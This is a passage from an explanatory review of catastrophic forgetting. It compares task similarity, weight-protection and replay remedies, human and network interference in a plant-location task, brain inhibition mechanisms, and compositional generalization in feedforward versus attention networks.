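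They also trained a linear probe for the first task on the hidden activity after forgetting. With five categories, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network | Accuracy on task 1 before task 2 | After task 2 | Linear probe after task 2 | Linear probe on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

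The probe recovered most of what the networks had lost. The last column shows that this recovery was not mainly due to the probe's own training. The probe also relied more on the earlier layers than one trained before the forgetting.

Part of the damage comes from the new output weights. The networks forgot less when Ramasesh and colleagues trained only these weights for up to five passes through the new data before training the rest of the network. Untrained output weights produce large errors, and correcting those errors also changes the shared layers unless the output weights are trained first. The detour of the trained unit at V = 1 probably has the same cause.

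However, large weight changes near the output do not always cause forgetting. When Ramasesh and colleagues rotated the second task's features so that they no longer overlapped with those of the first, the last layer's weights changed substantially, but the network could still perform the first task.

Masip and colleagues studied individual features in a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention. They trained it on CIFAR-10 as a series of five tasks with two categories each, and repeated the experiment four times. To track how each feature's direction and strength changed from task to task, they used a crosscoder, a separate network that represents the activity of several versions of a model with one common set of features.

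In the layer just before the output, a task's most important features grew stronger while the network learned the task and usually faded afterwards. Their overlap with other features did not increase much. Masip and colleagues then built new output weights from the features' current directions, which should have restored performance if the old weights had merely been pointing the wrong way. This restored performance only on the first task, which shared features with the second, and helped only marginally on the others. Masip and colleagues conclude that fading was the main cause of the drop in performance.

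This can be reconciled with the table above, where a probe recovered most of the accuracy, because that probe could draw on every layer, while Masip and colleagues repaired only the reading of the last one. Information may fade near the output and still be available in earlier layers. The two studies differ on those earlier layers, which stayed stable in the older networks but used more of their capacity for the tracked features in the transformer. Masip and colleagues treat this as preliminary, since they studied one small case and a crosscoder only approximates the features a network uses.

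They also restate the effect of similarity in terms of features. If two tasks activate different features, training on the new task does not change the old task's features. If the tasks use the same features in the same way, training preserves them. The damage is greatest when the new task activates the old features but must use them differently.

### Protecting important weights, or replaying old examples

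If forgetting happens because training moves a unit that the old task needs, one remedy is to make that unit harder to move. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss for the new task B:

loss = loss on B + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task. Fᵢ measures how strongly the old task's answers depend on that weight. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the answer, a quantity that comes from the Fisher information in statistics. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

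The two-weight model from the worked example is a best case for the method. The input A = (1, 0) uses only the first weight, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Plain gradient descent on B moved both weights and made the answer on A wrong. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at (1, −1.25), the only setting that answers both A and B correctly.

The method works less well when the old task depends on several weights together. If A sent equal numbers through both weights, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the answer on A unchanged. The penalty would still discourage this harmless change because it treats each weight separately.

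In the teacher-student experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the penalty pushed the student towards recruiting the idle unit. More similar tasks required a larger λ for this to happen, since the tendency to reuse the trained unit was stronger. At λ = 10,000, the error on task 1 followed almost the same course however similar the tasks were. But the student learned task 2 more slowly, and its progress levelled off because it could no longer adjust the trained unit.

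They compared the penalty with replay of examples from teacher 1. For nearly identical and for unrelated tasks, replay was far better than the penalty, and the student kept improving at both tasks. For a range of intermediate similarities, though, replay did worse than the penalty, even at the highest replay frequency they tried. This is surprising because many researchers regard replay as the most reliable remedy.

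To see whether mixed training was simply hard at these similarities, Lee and colleagues reset the student to random weights at the switch and trained it on both tasks. At intermediate similarity, this gave better results on both tasks than continuing from the solution to task 1. They call the disadvantage of continuing from the old solution catastrophic slowing. The old solution was a poor starting point because the trained unit was already partly useful for both tasks and not separated from either.

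Lee and colleagues' 2021 study had found a related problem without replay. Students whose two teachers were more similar made faster progress on task 2 at first, but only those whose teachers were nearly unrelated later reached a low error. The others remained stuck at a higher error, although the same student could easily learn teacher 2 when starting from random weights.

In the image classifiers, Ramasesh and colleagues found that both methods worked mainly by keeping the layers near the output from changing, and that strengthening either method made those layers change less.

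### When the peak disappears

This account assumes that the student has used one unit for task 1 and left the other free. Lee and colleagues said that their hypothesis would probably fail without such specialisation. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether the student specialises depends heavily on its starting weights.

They explain this with a simplified linear network that has two hidden units. For each unit, the square of its output weight minus the squared length of its incoming weights stays constant throughout training. The unit with the larger difference learns faster. If its difference is large enough compared with the other unit's, it fits the whole task before the other has learned much, and the other unit stays free. If the two units start with similar differences, they share the task.

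When both units shared task 1, the student had no idle unit available for task 2, so it reused both. Forgetting then fell steadily as similarity rose, without a peak in the middle. The same happened in specialised students when one of the new output weights started much larger than the other, because this pushed the student towards reuse. Jarvis and colleagues found similar results on a task built from handwritten digits. In these cases, unrelated tasks, which a specialised student can keep apart, do the most damage, so the absence of a peak is not an advantage.

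Specialisation also determined whether elastic weight consolidation worked. In a specialised student, penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001 each gave low error on both tasks. When the units had shared task 1, they were equally important, so the penalty could not protect one more than another. A strength of 1 then prevented the student from learning task 2, and a strength of 0.000001 let it forget task 1.

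In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) used ten hidden units in the student and five in each teacher. They found the peak when they switched tasks before the student had specialised. In students that had specialised, forgetting at equal progress on task 2 fell steadily as similarity increased. This is the reverse of what Jarvis and colleagues' account would suggest.

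The starting weights may explain half of the conflict. Marchetta and colleagues gave their specialised students large initial output weights for task 2 on the same units that task 1 had been set up to use. Jarvis and colleagues also saw the peak vanish under similar conditions. The starting weights do not explain why the peak appeared in students that had not specialised. So far, there is good evidence that some networks have a peak, but no simple rule for predicting which ones will.

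To test the mechanism more directly, Marchetta and colleagues ranked the student's hidden units by the size of their output weights for task 1, froze the top five, and let only the other five change. This greatly reduced the peak, and the student still learned task 2 about as well. The choice of units mattered, not just the number of weights free to change. Freezing five units at random helped less, and freezing the five least important units increased forgetting because it concentrated all the changes on the units that task 1 needed.

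Most of these tests used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models that keeps the trained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. LoRA alone caused less forgetting than ordinary training before specialisation and just as much afterwards. Adding the freezing rule to LoRA also gave the least forgetting in an image classifier that learned 50 categories and then ten more. However, once the teachers' individual units mattered, a student with eight of its ten units frozen could not learn task 2 properly, because it needed about five free units to copy the second teacher.

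### Different kinds of similarity

V describes only the teachers' hidden units, but two tasks can also differ in how they use the same features. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling small digits from large ones may need the same features with different output weights. In a 2021 study of larger networks, Lee and colleagues varied feature similarity and output-weight similarity separately. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal. Peak error was lowest for tasks with unrelated features and identical output weights. After long training, however, error was lowest for tasks that matched in both respects, because the student eventually recovered from the early rise in error.

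*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that gradually changing a teacher network's output weights caused more forgetting than changing its earlier layers. A new task that uses the old features but requires different outputs can therefore cause more forgetting than one that requires new features.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found no peak in forgetting when similarity meant the number of categories two tasks shared. The network learned a first task, four others, and then a final task that shared some of the first one's categories. It forgot more when the final task shared fewer categories. Shared categories probably act like replay, since the final task repeats some of the old categories with the same correct answers. In the teacher-student experiment, by contrast, a moderately similar task activates the trained unit but requires different answers from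 it.

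## People and networks on the same two tasks

New learning can also harm what people already know, which psychologists call retroactive interference. Someone who speaks French will pick up Italian faster than Korean, but Italian words may then slip into their French. Researchers still often contrast human memory with the forgetfulness of neural networks. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this contrast in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* by giving people and networks the same two tasks in the same order.

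### The plant task

Participants saw six invented plants and used a dial to place each one on a ring representing locations on a planet. They gave the plant's summer location, saw the correct one, and then did the same for winter. In task A, every plant's winter location was at the same angle from its summer location, for example 120° clockwise. The summer locations were arbitrary, so people had to memorise them, but anyone who had worked out the angle could derive the winter location from the summer location they had just seen. Participants never saw the correct winter location for one plant, so their winter answers for it showed whether they had generalised the rule.

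Participants then learned task B, which had six new plants, without being told that the task had changed. The rule stayed the same for 103 people (the "same" condition), shifted by 30° for 101 ("near"), and shifted by 180° for another 101 ("far"). Each task lasted ten rounds, and each round showed every plant once in each season. Participants were then retested on the task A plants, with feedback only for summer so that they could not relearn the old rule from corrections. The experiment took about 35 minutes. Holton and colleagues ran it once as a discovery study and again as a replication, and registered their main hypotheses in advance.

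Each person had a matching network, which trained on the same plants in the same order. It had one input unit for each of the twelve plants, 50 hidden units, and four outputs for the sines and cosines of the summer and winter angles. The network was linear, so it computed only weighted sums. It needed two layers of weights because a one-layer network would have separate weights for each plant, so learning about one plant could not help with another.

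### How the study measured transfer and interference

Accuracy is 1 minus the error divided by 180°, the largest possible error. A perfect answer scores 1 and random guessing averages 0.5. Transfer is the accuracy of the winter answers when the task B plants first appear, minus their accuracy when the task A plants last appeared. A value near zero means the rule carried over to the new plants, and a negative value means accuracy fell at the switch.

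To measure interference, Holton and colleagues took each winter answer in the retest and calculated its angle x from the true summer location. This angle is the rule that the learner seems to be applying. They then fitted a mixture of two bell curves to each learner's angles:

p(x) = π × V(x; rule B, κ) + (1 − π) × V(x; rule A, κ)

V is the von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle, and κ determines how tightly the answers cluster around a rule. The weight π is the probability of answering with rule B and serves as the measure of interference. It has no meaning in the "same" condition, where the two rules coincide.

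### Near rules help more and harm more

The table gives the differences between conditions, with 95% confidence intervals for people. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the spread within the groups.

| Comparison | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, same minus far | 0.24 (0.19 to 0.29), d = 1.33 | 0.94, d = 85 |
| Transfer, near minus far | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23), d = 0.93 | 0.8, d = 63 |
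| Interference, near minus far | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31), d = 0.53 | about 1 |

In both people and networks, a more similar rule gave better transfer, and the near rule caused more interference than the far one. The effect on interference in people was similar in the two samples (d = 0.55 in the first and 0.50 in the second). The values of d for the networks were very large, mostly because networks in the same condition differed so little from one another.

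The networks kept applying the old rule almost unchanged after the switch. In the near condition, their accuracy dropped by 0.17, or 30/180, which is the drop expected from applying rule A exactly. In the far condition, it dropped by nearly the whole scale, so they placed the new plants almost opposite their correct winter locations. People's first answers in the far condition were spread widely around the ring. A person can probably drop a rule after it fails on one or two plants, but a network that learns in small steps cannot.

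The human interference figures leave out 28 people who kept using rule A throughout task B. Holton and colleagues had planned this exclusion, reasoning that someone who has not learned rule B cannot suffer interference from it. But 21 of the 28 were in the near group. They would presumably have kept using rule A in the retest, so leaving them out raises that group's average interference. The result therefore applies to people who learned rule B, and is weaker evidence of how often a similar task disrupts an earlier one.

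### Shared and separate subspaces

Each plant has its own input unit, so its hidden representation consists of the weights that leave that unit. Training on new plants does not change the weights leaving an old plant's unit, so all the interference must come from the output weights, which all the plants share. In the teacher-student experiment, by contrast, each task had its own output weights, and the damage came from the weights below them.

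Under the first-order rule, the gradient overlap of two plants is then the inner product of their hidden representations. Holton and colleagues found that after task A, the plants' representations lay in a plane within the 50-dimensional space of hidden activity. In the same and near conditions, the representations of the task B plants lay in that plane too, at an angle of 0°. In the far condition, they lay in a plane at 90° to it. The inner products between old and new plants were then zero, so learning the new rule did not change the old answers.

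A shift of 180° leads to a separate plane because the two tasks' targets are orthogonal. Suppose rule A is 90° and a plant's summer location is 0°. Its summer target is (1, 0) and its winter target is (0, 1). Under the far rule, a plant with the same summer location has the same summer target but the opposite winter target, (0, −1), so the inner product of the full targets is 1 − 1 = 0. The same cancellation occurs for any pair of plants from the two tasks. With a shift of 30°, the planes that contain the two tasks' targets are only 15° apart.

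Rules that differ by 180° are therefore unrelated for a linear network, although a person might well consider "the opposite side" closely related to the old rule. Similarity here depends on how the network codes the answers, much as it depended on how the images were coded in the experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues.

The same calculation explains the speed of learning. When a network gets summer feedback on a new plant, it moves the plant's hidden representation within the plane that the output weights already use. Those weights then produce a winter answer at the old angle, which needs only a small correction if the new rule is near. If the new rule is far, the winter feedback reverses the movement caused by the summer feedback, and the network makes little progress until it has built up directions it was not using before. The learning curves fit this account. Error on task B fell at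 once in the same and near conditions, but in the far condition it stayed level at first, as it had at the start of task A.

### Lumpers and splitters

The average for the near group combines two kinds of people. Some mostly used rule B in the retest and others mostly returned to rule A, so interference scores clustered at the two ends of the scale. Holton and colleagues call the first kind lumpers and the second splitters, Charles Darwin's words for naturalists who merged species and those who divided them. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 38 were lumpers.

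This classification used only the retest, so the rest of the experiment could show whether the two groups had also learned differently. Lumpers lost less accuracy when task B began (d = 0.89) and did better on the plant without winter feedback (d = 0.62). Splitters remembered the arbitrary summer locations better (d = 0.76), so it is unlikely that they had just tried less hard. When asked at the end whether each plant had first appeared in the first or second half, splitters were right 90% of the time and lumpers 76%.

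Splitters seem to have relied more on memorised locations and lumpers more on the rule. In the retest, the lumpers' answers were tightly clustered but shifted towards rule B, while the splitters' answers were more scattered but closer to the correct answers on average. On this reading, splitters avoided interference partly because they relied less on a rule that could be overwritten.

### Small and large initial weights

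The networks so far started with very small weights. Holton and colleagues made networks behave like splitters by making the initial weights between the inputs and the hidden units much larger, drawing them from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.001. They kept the output weights small in both cases.

With large initial weights, every plant initially produces a strong random pattern of hidden activity. Random patterns across 50 units are nearly at right angles to one another, so the network can learn the answers mainly by adjusting its output weights, leaving the patterns mostly unchanged. In this kind of learning, which researchers call lazy, what the network learns about one plant does little to help or disrupt what it learns about the others. With small initial weights, the patterns are too weak to be useful and training has to build them up. In this case, called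 rich learning, the patterns take on the structure of the task, which here is a plane in which all the plants follow one rule.

| Measure (near condition) | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | low by definition | high by definition | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Transfer | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
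| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Angle between the two tasks' subspaces | unknown | unknown | 75° | 0.5° |

The table gives the networks' summer accuracy over their first 120 trials, to match the amount of training people had. Every difference between lazy and rich networks is in the same direction as the difference between splitters and lumpers, but the sizes do not match as well. Lazy networks barely beat chance on the plant without winter feedback, while splitters generalised to it fairly well.

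Holton and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, replay and networks divided into modules, but lazy learning best reproduced the splitters' combination of little interference and weak generalisation. However, lazy learning depends on the scale of a network's initial weights, which has no obvious counterpart in the brain.

Training history may also influence which kind of solution a learner finds. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Summerfield (2026) reports that people and networks both tend to learn rules that are too simple for the data, and that the networks' hidden representations become compressed as this happens. Teaching simple rules before the exceptions helped both to overcome this, and it helped more when they had already been practising simple tasks. If practice can compress a learner's representations, a person's lumping may partly reflect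 past practice and not only a lasting trait.

Rich learning protected unrelated tasks in Holton and colleagues' linear networks, where far tasks occupied separate subspaces, but it does not do so in every network. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same three levels of similarity and compares a single network with one divided into modules. As the initial weights became smaller, which makes learning richer, interference in the single network grew for far tasks as well as near ones, and accuracy on the retest fell most in the far condition. Interference stayed low throughout in the modular network. With large initial weights, the division mattered much less, and *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) reports that the hidden representations of the two architectures had broadly similar geometry.

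### How far the likeness goes

Holton and colleagues call the patterns in people and networks surprisingly similar. The order of the conditions is the same, but the amounts of interference differ greatly. In the near condition, the average rich network answered with rule B almost every time, while fewer than half of the people mostly did so. A mixture of lazy and rich networks comes closer to the human average, but they added the lazy networks after seeing that people differed.

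Part of the gap comes from the amount of training. The networks went through each person's schedule 100 times, so they practised every plant about 1,000 times in each season, compared with ten times for a person. The networks had almost no error left by the end of each task, whereas people in the near group averaged 0.87 winter accuracy in task B. A network that trains its shared output weights until it applies rule B perfectly is unlikely to retain an earlier rule that depended on the same weights.

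The retest also measures which rule people apply, and they may remember a rule they don't apply. Nobody told them that the task had changed or that the old rule applied again, so a lumper could reasonably have concluded that the angle between the seasons had shifted for every plant. Lumpers could still tell three times out of four which half of the experiment a plant came from, so many of them probably had enough information to keep the tasks apart. The interference in the networks is overwriting, because the output weights that produced rule A have changed, but in people it might be either overwriting or a choice of the more recent rule.

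Lumpers' answers fitted a single rule that had moved from A to B, as expected from overwriting. In the far group, the errors looked more like people occasionally swapping between two rules they still had. However, the study did not record brain activity, so it cannot show whether people stored the rules in shared or separate representations.

The linear network shows that the trade-off can arise without any special memory system. The main behavioural effects also appeared in networks with a simple nonlinearity, but Holton and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work. These networks cannot reproduce the division of labour between hippocampus and neocortex that McClelland and colleagues proposed, or the slow consolidation of memories it involves. Consolidation also has little time to act in people during a 35-minute experiment. It is also unknown whether a lumper in this task would be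 a lumper in another task, or a week later.

### Brain activity while two tasks compete

Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, found that when people learned two partly similar tasks, the similarity made learning harder from the start. They recorded participants' brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Participants predicted whether a seed would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on amounts of water and light, shown by the opacity of pictures of a drop and a sun. For the other kind, it depended on the horizontal and vertical position of a dot. Every trial showed both displays, and the seed indicated which one mattered.

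In the same-structure group, both kinds of seed grew when their two relevant features had roughly equal values. In the different-structure group, this rule held for water and light, but in the other task a high value on one feature had to be paired with a low value on the other. Each group had 27 people, and the two tasks alternated throughout training.

Menghi and colleagues found that the same-structure group was right on 60% of training trials and the different-structure group on 67% (d = 0.80), although they had expected a shared structure to help. In the later test the gap was no longer statistically significant, and the groups did about equally well on new combinations.

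Brain activity changed over the same period. During training in the same-structure group, matching positions in the two tasks produced similar patterns of activity. In the test, matching positions produced less similar patterns than non-matching ones, as they did in the different-structure group. Menghi and colleagues interpret this as the brain learning to encode the tasks separately. This is plausible, but a negative correlation means the two codes are still related, since fully independent codes would have a correlation of zero. One of the two analyses of the same-structure group in the test was also not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Activity changed as performance improved, but the results don't show that one caused the other.

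In their network model, the effect of a shared structure depended on how the two tasks' features were aligned. When the features entered the network along unrelated directions, learning was equally fast whether or not the structures matched. When the features were identical, a shared structure made learning much faster, because the network could treat the tasks as one without using the cue. When the features were only partly aligned, networks learned more slowly with a shared structure than with different structures, because they took longer to separate the two representations.

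In Holton and colleagues' study, similarity sped up the learning of task B but caused harm later. Menghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training schedule, since their tasks alternated and Holton's came in blocks. People who learn one task at a time can reuse a rule they have already learned, whereas people who learn both together have to form two rules at once, which may be hard to tell apart. But the studies also differed in that Menghi's participants had to ignore the other task's features on every trial, while each of Holton's plants belonged to only one task.

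### Inhibition as a way to limit interference

Two studies from 2026 examine whether inhibition, in which some neurons suppress the activity of others, helps keep memories apart in the brain. Marcos (2026), in *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, describes experiments that changed inhibition in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, in mice. Mice with less inhibition while encoding overlapping experiences later distinguished them better, but their memories became more vulnerable to interference. With more inhibition, memories were more stable, but the mice could no longer tell similar experiences apart. The experiments confirmed both drawbacks, which a computational model had predicted.

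This trade-off differs from the one in the plant task, where the splitters remembered individual plants better and also suffered less interference. Evidently, sensitivity to small differences does not always come with protection from later learning. In the model, the vulnerability mattered most when there were many memories to store, which would hardly be the case with twelve plants.

In *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, Onasch, Miehl and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites. In their simulated circuits, inhibition determines which branches can learn in a given context and protects the connections on the others. A neuron can then belong to several groups of cells that each store a different memory, using a different branch for each group. The memories share the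 neuron but not the connections that learning changes. This mechanism protects whole branches, whereas elastic weight consolidation protects single weights.

The simulated circuits formed overlapping groups without erasing earlier ones and could recall a group from part of its input. They could also use sounds to separate images that looked alike, according to *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary by the Munich research cluster SyNergy. All of this evidence comes from a model, and the journalist Natalia Mesa points out in The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) that the mechanism still needs experimental confirmation.

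Separate branches would also limit transfer, since learning in connections that serve only one context cannot help in another. The circuit needs a signal that identifies the current context, and in the plant task the only such signal was the appearance of plants that people had not seen before.

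## Familiar cues in new combinations: feedforward networks against networks with attention

A network with a compositional code can reuse familiar parts in a new combination. But if it gets the new task wrong, training it to correct the error changes parts that the old tasks also use. A very small model shows when this does lasting damage to performance on the old tasks.

### A model with only shared parts

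Suppose each task has a sensory cue, S1 or S2, and a motor cue, M1 or M2. The model stores a number u for each sensory cue and a number v for each motor cue, all starting at zero, and its output is u(S) + v(M). The model first learns that (S1, M1) should give 2. The smallest change that produces this output splits the 2 equally, so u1 = v1 = 1. The model then learns that (S2, M2) should give 0. Its output for that pair is already 0, so u2 and v2 stay at 0.

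The model now outputs 1 for each of the new pairs, (S1, M2) and (S2, M1). In case A, both should give 0. In case B, (S1, M2) should give 2 and (S2, M1) should give 0. The table shows what happens to the old answers when the model learns the new pairs one after the other, each time making the smallest change that fits the new pair.

| Stage | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | (S1, M1), should be 2 | (S2, M2), should be 0 |
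|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs learned | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Case A, after (S1, M2) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Case A, then (S2, M1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Case B, after (S1, M2) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Case B, then (S2, M1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

Each new pair shares one of its two cues with each old pair, so by the first-order rule every correction to a new pair moves both old answers by half as much. In case A both corrections are −1, and their effects on the old answers add up. In case B the corrections are +1 and −1, so the second cancels the effect of the first. Halfway through case B, the model would therefore show forgetting that disappears with more new learning.

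The two old answers add up to u1 + u2 + v1 + v2, and so do the two new ones. Shared parts can therefore handle all four tasks only if the required totals are equal. In case B both totals are 2. In case A the old answers add up to 2 and the new ones to 0, so even replaying the old pairs could only produce a compromise. To get all four answers right, the model would need a conjunctive unit that is active for only one pair. For example, the unit could add 2 for (S1, M1) while all the shared numbers are zero.

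Even in case B, the two old pairs do not determine the new answers. Setting u1 = 2 and v1 = 0 would have fitted the old pairs just as well and given both new answers correctly without further training, while u1 = 0 and v1 = 2 would have made both new answers wrong by 2. But if the model trains on a mix of (S1, M1), (S2, M2) and (S1, M2), the third pair shares a cue with each of the other two, so every solution that fits all three gives 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 for (S2, M1).

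### When a network memorizes part of the answer

A large enough nonlinear network can memorize any answers to its training pairs, but its responses to new pairs may still be additive. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) show this in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* for kernel models, which transform the input in a fixed way and train only the output weights. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. The response to a trained pair is then f1(S) + f2(M) + f12(S, M), where f12 is a conjunctive term specific to that pair. A new pair has no such term, so the response to it is just f1(S) + f2(M).

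The conjunctive term lets the model fit case A, but it can hurt generalization when the parts alone would be enough. Gradient descent finds the smallest output weights that fit the training data, which it does by splitting each answer between the parts and the conjunction. The model hasn't trained on the conjunction in a new pair, so it produces only the portion of the answer that comes from the parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

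For a family of addition problems whose numbers average zero, they calculate the leak exactly. The model's answer to a new sum is the right answer multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is how many of the numbers are paired with every other number in training. S measures how strongly the representation codes each component on its own. It is 0.5 if the representation codes only the components, and lower if it also codes their combinations. At S = 0.5, the factor m is 1 and the model's outputs for new sums are correct. At S = 0.4, with only one number paired with all the others, m is 2/3, so the model outputs about 4.7 for 3 + 4 instead of 7. With three such numbers, it outputs 6.

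Deep networks trained on images had the same problem. Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, learned to add pairs of handwritten digits, but their answers to new sums were too close to zero. This compression toward zero was stronger when the two digits stood close together, which made the hidden representation more conjunctive. Training on more combinations reduced the compression.

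### A grid of cues

Zhang and colleagues designed a set of tasks to test how a network's architecture and training tasks together affect generalization and forgetting. As in the earlier example with colours and fingers, each task pairs a sensory cue, which indicates the relevant feature of a stimulus, with a motor cue, which indicates the finger to use. That feature's value then determines which hand to use. In the task "colour, index finger", for example, red might require the left index finger and blue the right one.

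The rule that links feature values to sides is the same for every finger. A network can therefore compute the side from the sensory cue and the stimulus, compute the finger from the motor cue, and combine the two for any pair of cues. All the tasks are compatible, as in case B, so one set of weights could perform them all, and a network that forgets has learned an unsuitable solution.

Zhang and colleagues used grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 cues. In the first phase, they trained a network on some of the combinations, in random order, until it made almost no errors. They then measured generalization as the network's accuracy on combinations it had not seen, without giving it feedback. In the second phase, they trained the network only on the new combinations, then tested it again on the old ones. Accuracy on this final test was their measure of stability.

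The feedforward networks (MLPs) received the cues and the stimulus together in the input layer. The attention networks processed the cues in a separate layer, which produced two sets of numbers that influenced stimulus processing at an early and a later stage. In the gating networks, these numbers multiplied the stimulus features and then the activity of a later layer. In the concatenation networks, they were added as extra inputs alongside the stimulus information at the same two stages.

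Gating suits these tasks because of how Zhang and colleagues coded the inputs. In the 2 × 2 grid, the code for a red triangle is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the cue for colour is (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying them position by position gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which keeps "red" and removes the shape. The network still has to learn which multipliers to use, but the values in the cue are already suitable. The motor cues match the arrangement of the output units in the same way.

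### Accuracy on new and old combinations

The table shows mean accuracy over 50 runs. Zhang and colleagues trained each network 70 times and kept the first 50 runs that exceeded 99% accuracy, so the results come from networks that had learned their tasks. Any range given for attention covers both the gating and the concatenation networks.

| Grid and tasks in the first phase | New tasks, MLP | New tasks, attention | Old tasks, MLP | Old tasks, attention |
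|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2, two tasks | about 24% | 23–25% | 68% | 89% (gating), 50% (concatenation) |
| 3 × 3, three tasks | about 24% | 23–25% | 55% | 60–76% |
| 4 × 4, eight tasks | 44% | 54–81% | 71% | 85–93% |
| 4 × 4, twelve tasks | 66% | 76–95% | 88% | 96–98% |

Zhang and colleagues call a set richer when it contains a larger share of the possible tasks. Richer sets improved both measures for all networks. In the 3 × 3 grid, going from three tasks to six raised accuracy on new tasks to 49% for the MLP and to 66–95% for the attention networks. In most grids, attention networks also forgot less.

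The smallest grid was the exception. There, the gating network kept 88.50% accuracy on the old tasks, but the concatenation network kept only 50.19%, below the MLP's 67.76%. Supplying the cues through a separate pathway was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, even with only four tasks.

No architecture generalized well from the two smallest sets, probably because the networks treated new tasks as old ones. In these sets, each sensory cue appears with only one motor cue. When a network sees the new pair (S1, M2), S1 is familiar from the old task (S1, M1) and M2 from (S2, M2). If it responds as it did to (S1, M1), it uses the wrong finger and always fails. If it responds as it did to (S2, M2), it uses the right finger but looks at the wrong feature, so it picks the correct side only half the time. Choosing between these responses at random gives 25%, close to the observed scores of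 about 24%, whereas guessing in the 3 × 3 grid would give only 17%.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found a similar problem in another cued task. A context cue showed which of two features determined the answer, but in the hardest version the cue alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Models that relied on this shortcut memorized the remaining examples and failed on the new combinations, where deep networks trained on images scored below chance. In Zhang and colleagues' smallest sets, the shortcut is even more reliable, since either cue alone identifies the whole task.

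### When training tasks link all the cues

Zhang and colleagues describe a set of training tasks as a graph in which each cue is a point and each task is a line between its sensory cue and its motor cue. The set is connected if there is a path along these lines from every cue to every other cue. In the additive model, the pairs (S1, M1) and (S2, M2) form a disconnected set, and adding (S1, M2) connects it.

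In the larger grids too, a disconnected set of training tasks doesn't determine how a network will answer new ones. Suppose a network has seen colour and shape only with the index and middle fingers, and size and orientation only with the ring and little fingers. It could code "left" as high activity in a hidden unit for the first group and low activity in that unit for the second. This network would perform all its training tasks perfectly, but press on the wrong side when a new task paired colour with the ring finger.

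This problem does not depend on the architecture. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) shows that, for a broad class of tasks, different rules can fit every training task in a disconnected set yet give different outputs on new tasks. No learner can tell from the training data which rule is right, though attention could still help by making a network more likely to learn the simpler one.

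To study the effect of connections separately from the number of tasks, Zhang and colleagues kept the number at eight and varied which eight they chose from the sixteen in the 4 × 4 grid. There are 12,870 such choices, but most differ only in how the cues are labelled. Of the 32 that differ in structure, 17 are connected and 15 are disconnected. They first compared two connected sets with two disconnected ones.

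| Measure | MLP, connected | MLP, disconnected | Attention, connected | Attention, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new tasks | 38–43% | 0–16% | 54–88% | 0–65% |
| Accuracy on old tasks after new training | 57–73% | 1–52% | 89–98% | 15–90% |

The networks did better with connected sets on both measures, but one of the disconnected sets makes the comparison less fair. In that set, no task links M3 or M4 to any other cue, so the networks never used these two fingers in the first phase, yet every new task requires one of them. A network that has never had to respond with a finger will almost never choose it, which probably explains the accuracy of 0%. The other disconnected set is the better test of missing links. On the new tasks in that set, the MLP scored 16%, hardly above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

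The results for richness also depend on connections. Linking 2n cues takes at least 2n − 1 tasks. The poorest sets in each grid contain only n tasks, so they cannot be connected. The richest 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 sets contain every cue and enough tasks that they must be connected. Comparing poor sets with rich ones therefore also compares disconnected sets with connected ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that richer sets tend to have more connections. The richest 4 × 4 set also provides three times as many training examples per pass as the poorest, since every task contributes 5,000. The connected sets with eight tasks give the clearest evidence on structure, because they all have the same number of tasks and the same amount of data.

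### Why MLPs forgot more in tightly linked sets

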